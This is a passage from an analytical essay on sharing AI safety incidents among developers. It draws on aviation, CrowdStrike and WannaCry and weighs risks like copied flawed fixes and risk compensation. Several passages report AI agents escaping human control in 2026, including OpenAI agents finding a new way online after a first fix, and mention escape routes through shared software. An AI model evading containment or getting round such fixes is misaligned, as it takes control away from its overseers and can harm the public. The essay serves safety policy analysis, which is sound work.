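People can draw different lessons from the same event. March and colleagues caution that these methods don't guarantee valid knowledge, or even agreement. Interpretations of the Hugging Face attack diverged within days. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports two of them. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, called the attack a warning shot "to not make them smarter". Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, thought developers should test and contain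 their systems more thoroughly before release. A sharing scheme could spread Timsah's lesson fairly easily, but it has no obvious way to act on Soares's, which he thinks will probably take global collaboration.

Pooling helps people recognise rare events. Tamuz notes that analysts with reports from the whole country can see a pattern in events that one airline might dismiss as isolated. But NASA removes the airlines' names from the reports, so its analysts can't find faults specific to one airline.

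The lessons also have to stay relevant. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) argues that airliners became extremely reliable because manufacturers spent decades refining the same basic design and learning from its crashes. When they departed from that design, many of the lessons no longer applied. Concorde flew only about 50,000 times and had one fatal crash, which made it roughly ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. Downer thinks the nuclear industry can't copy aviation's method because there are too few reactors and their designs vary too much.

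AI developers have an enormous number of runs to learn from, but their designs change quickly. And if the first serious accident is the catastrophe, they can't use earlier serious accidents to improve their systems.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that a sample of past events can't reliably show how likely the next event is to be of a new kind, even to within a fixed percentage of the true probability, unless we assume something about how the probabilities are distributed. An exchange with a million reports could therefore still leave developers unsure whether the chance of a new kind of failure is one in a thousand or one in a million.

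### Could everyone adopt the same flawed correction?

Sharing can spread mistakes as well as lessons. After the first 737 MAX crash, airlines around the world received the same inadequate instructions. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. OpenAI's first correction in July 2026 worked for only days before its agents found another way to get online, so competitors that copied it would have gained little.

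Copying one correction can be safer than having each developer write its own, though. Suppose any correction has a 10% chance of being flawed, and a flawed one gives each developer using it a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If 20 developers each write their own, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5%. If they all copy the same one, it is 6.4%, because there is a 90% chance that the shared correction has no flaw.

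Copying safeguards is worse when one has to back up another. Downer explains that engineers calculate very low failure rates by multiplying the chances that two parts will fail, which works only if the parts fail independently. But a single event can affect both parts, for example when a flock of birds hits both engines of a plane. If a catastrophe would require safeguards to fail at two developers at once, and each has a 10% chance of failing, the risk is 1% when the safeguards fail independently and 10% when they are identical and so fail together.

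The tests that SAFE plans to publish would help, because each developer could use them to check whether a correction, even one it designed itself, works on its own systems. A few developers could also try a correction before the rest adopt it, although the rest would then wait longer for it.

### Could the details help attackers or competitors?

Attackers can learn which weakness to look for from a report that explains how an agent escaped. In April 2017, a group of hackers leaked a tool that the US National Security Agency had used to break into Windows computers. Within a month, other hackers had built it into a program called WannaCry, which infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many users hadn't installed it. A safety report differs from a leaked tool, but a careless one could do similar damage before users install a fix.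 Agents with internet access might also read the report.

Developers can reduce this risk by first warning the organizations that need to make a correction, and publishing the details later. They can also describe the check, such as looking for a route to the internet through shared software, without describing the attack. But secrecy leaves developers outside the group exposed for longer.

Competitors might use safety lessons to build more capable models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of safety research. It then helped make chatbots popular, and other developers adopted it. An incident report could have a similar effect if it described a new training method to explain what went wrong. The Frontier Model Forum forbids its members to use shared information this way, but a researcher who has read about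 a promising method can't easily forget it. Since a developer that doesn't use a method can't be affected by its faults, the safest course is to leave such methods out of reports unless other developers already use them.

### Would developers take more risks?

Developers that feel protected by each other's warnings might test less or release models sooner. Gordon and colleagues' model shows how this could happen, because firms in it cut their own security spending when they share information. The best-known evidence comes from driving. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives saved. But in 2003 the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat-belt laws saved lives, and they saw no significant sign that drivers had become more reckless.

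In the near-miss example, greater risk-taking matters mainly because of the correction delay. If developers took twice as many risks of the same kind, accidents and near misses would both double, so a warning would be as likely as before to precede the first accident. But twice as many accidents would happen while developers were still making the correction. The chance of a catastrophe would rise from 15% to 21% with 5 developers and from 30% to 45% with 20, still far below the 88% for 20 developers that don't share. The 20 that share could get back to 30% by making corrections twice as fast.

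New kinds of risk are more dangerous because near misses from the old kinds give no warning of them. A developer might see that incident sharing had made its hacking tests safer and decide it could now let agents run its research with little supervision. The number of reported near misses shouldn't count as evidence for a decision like that.

News of an incident elsewhere can also make developers more careful, as it did at Anthropic in July, so the extra risk-taking is more likely after a long period with few reports.
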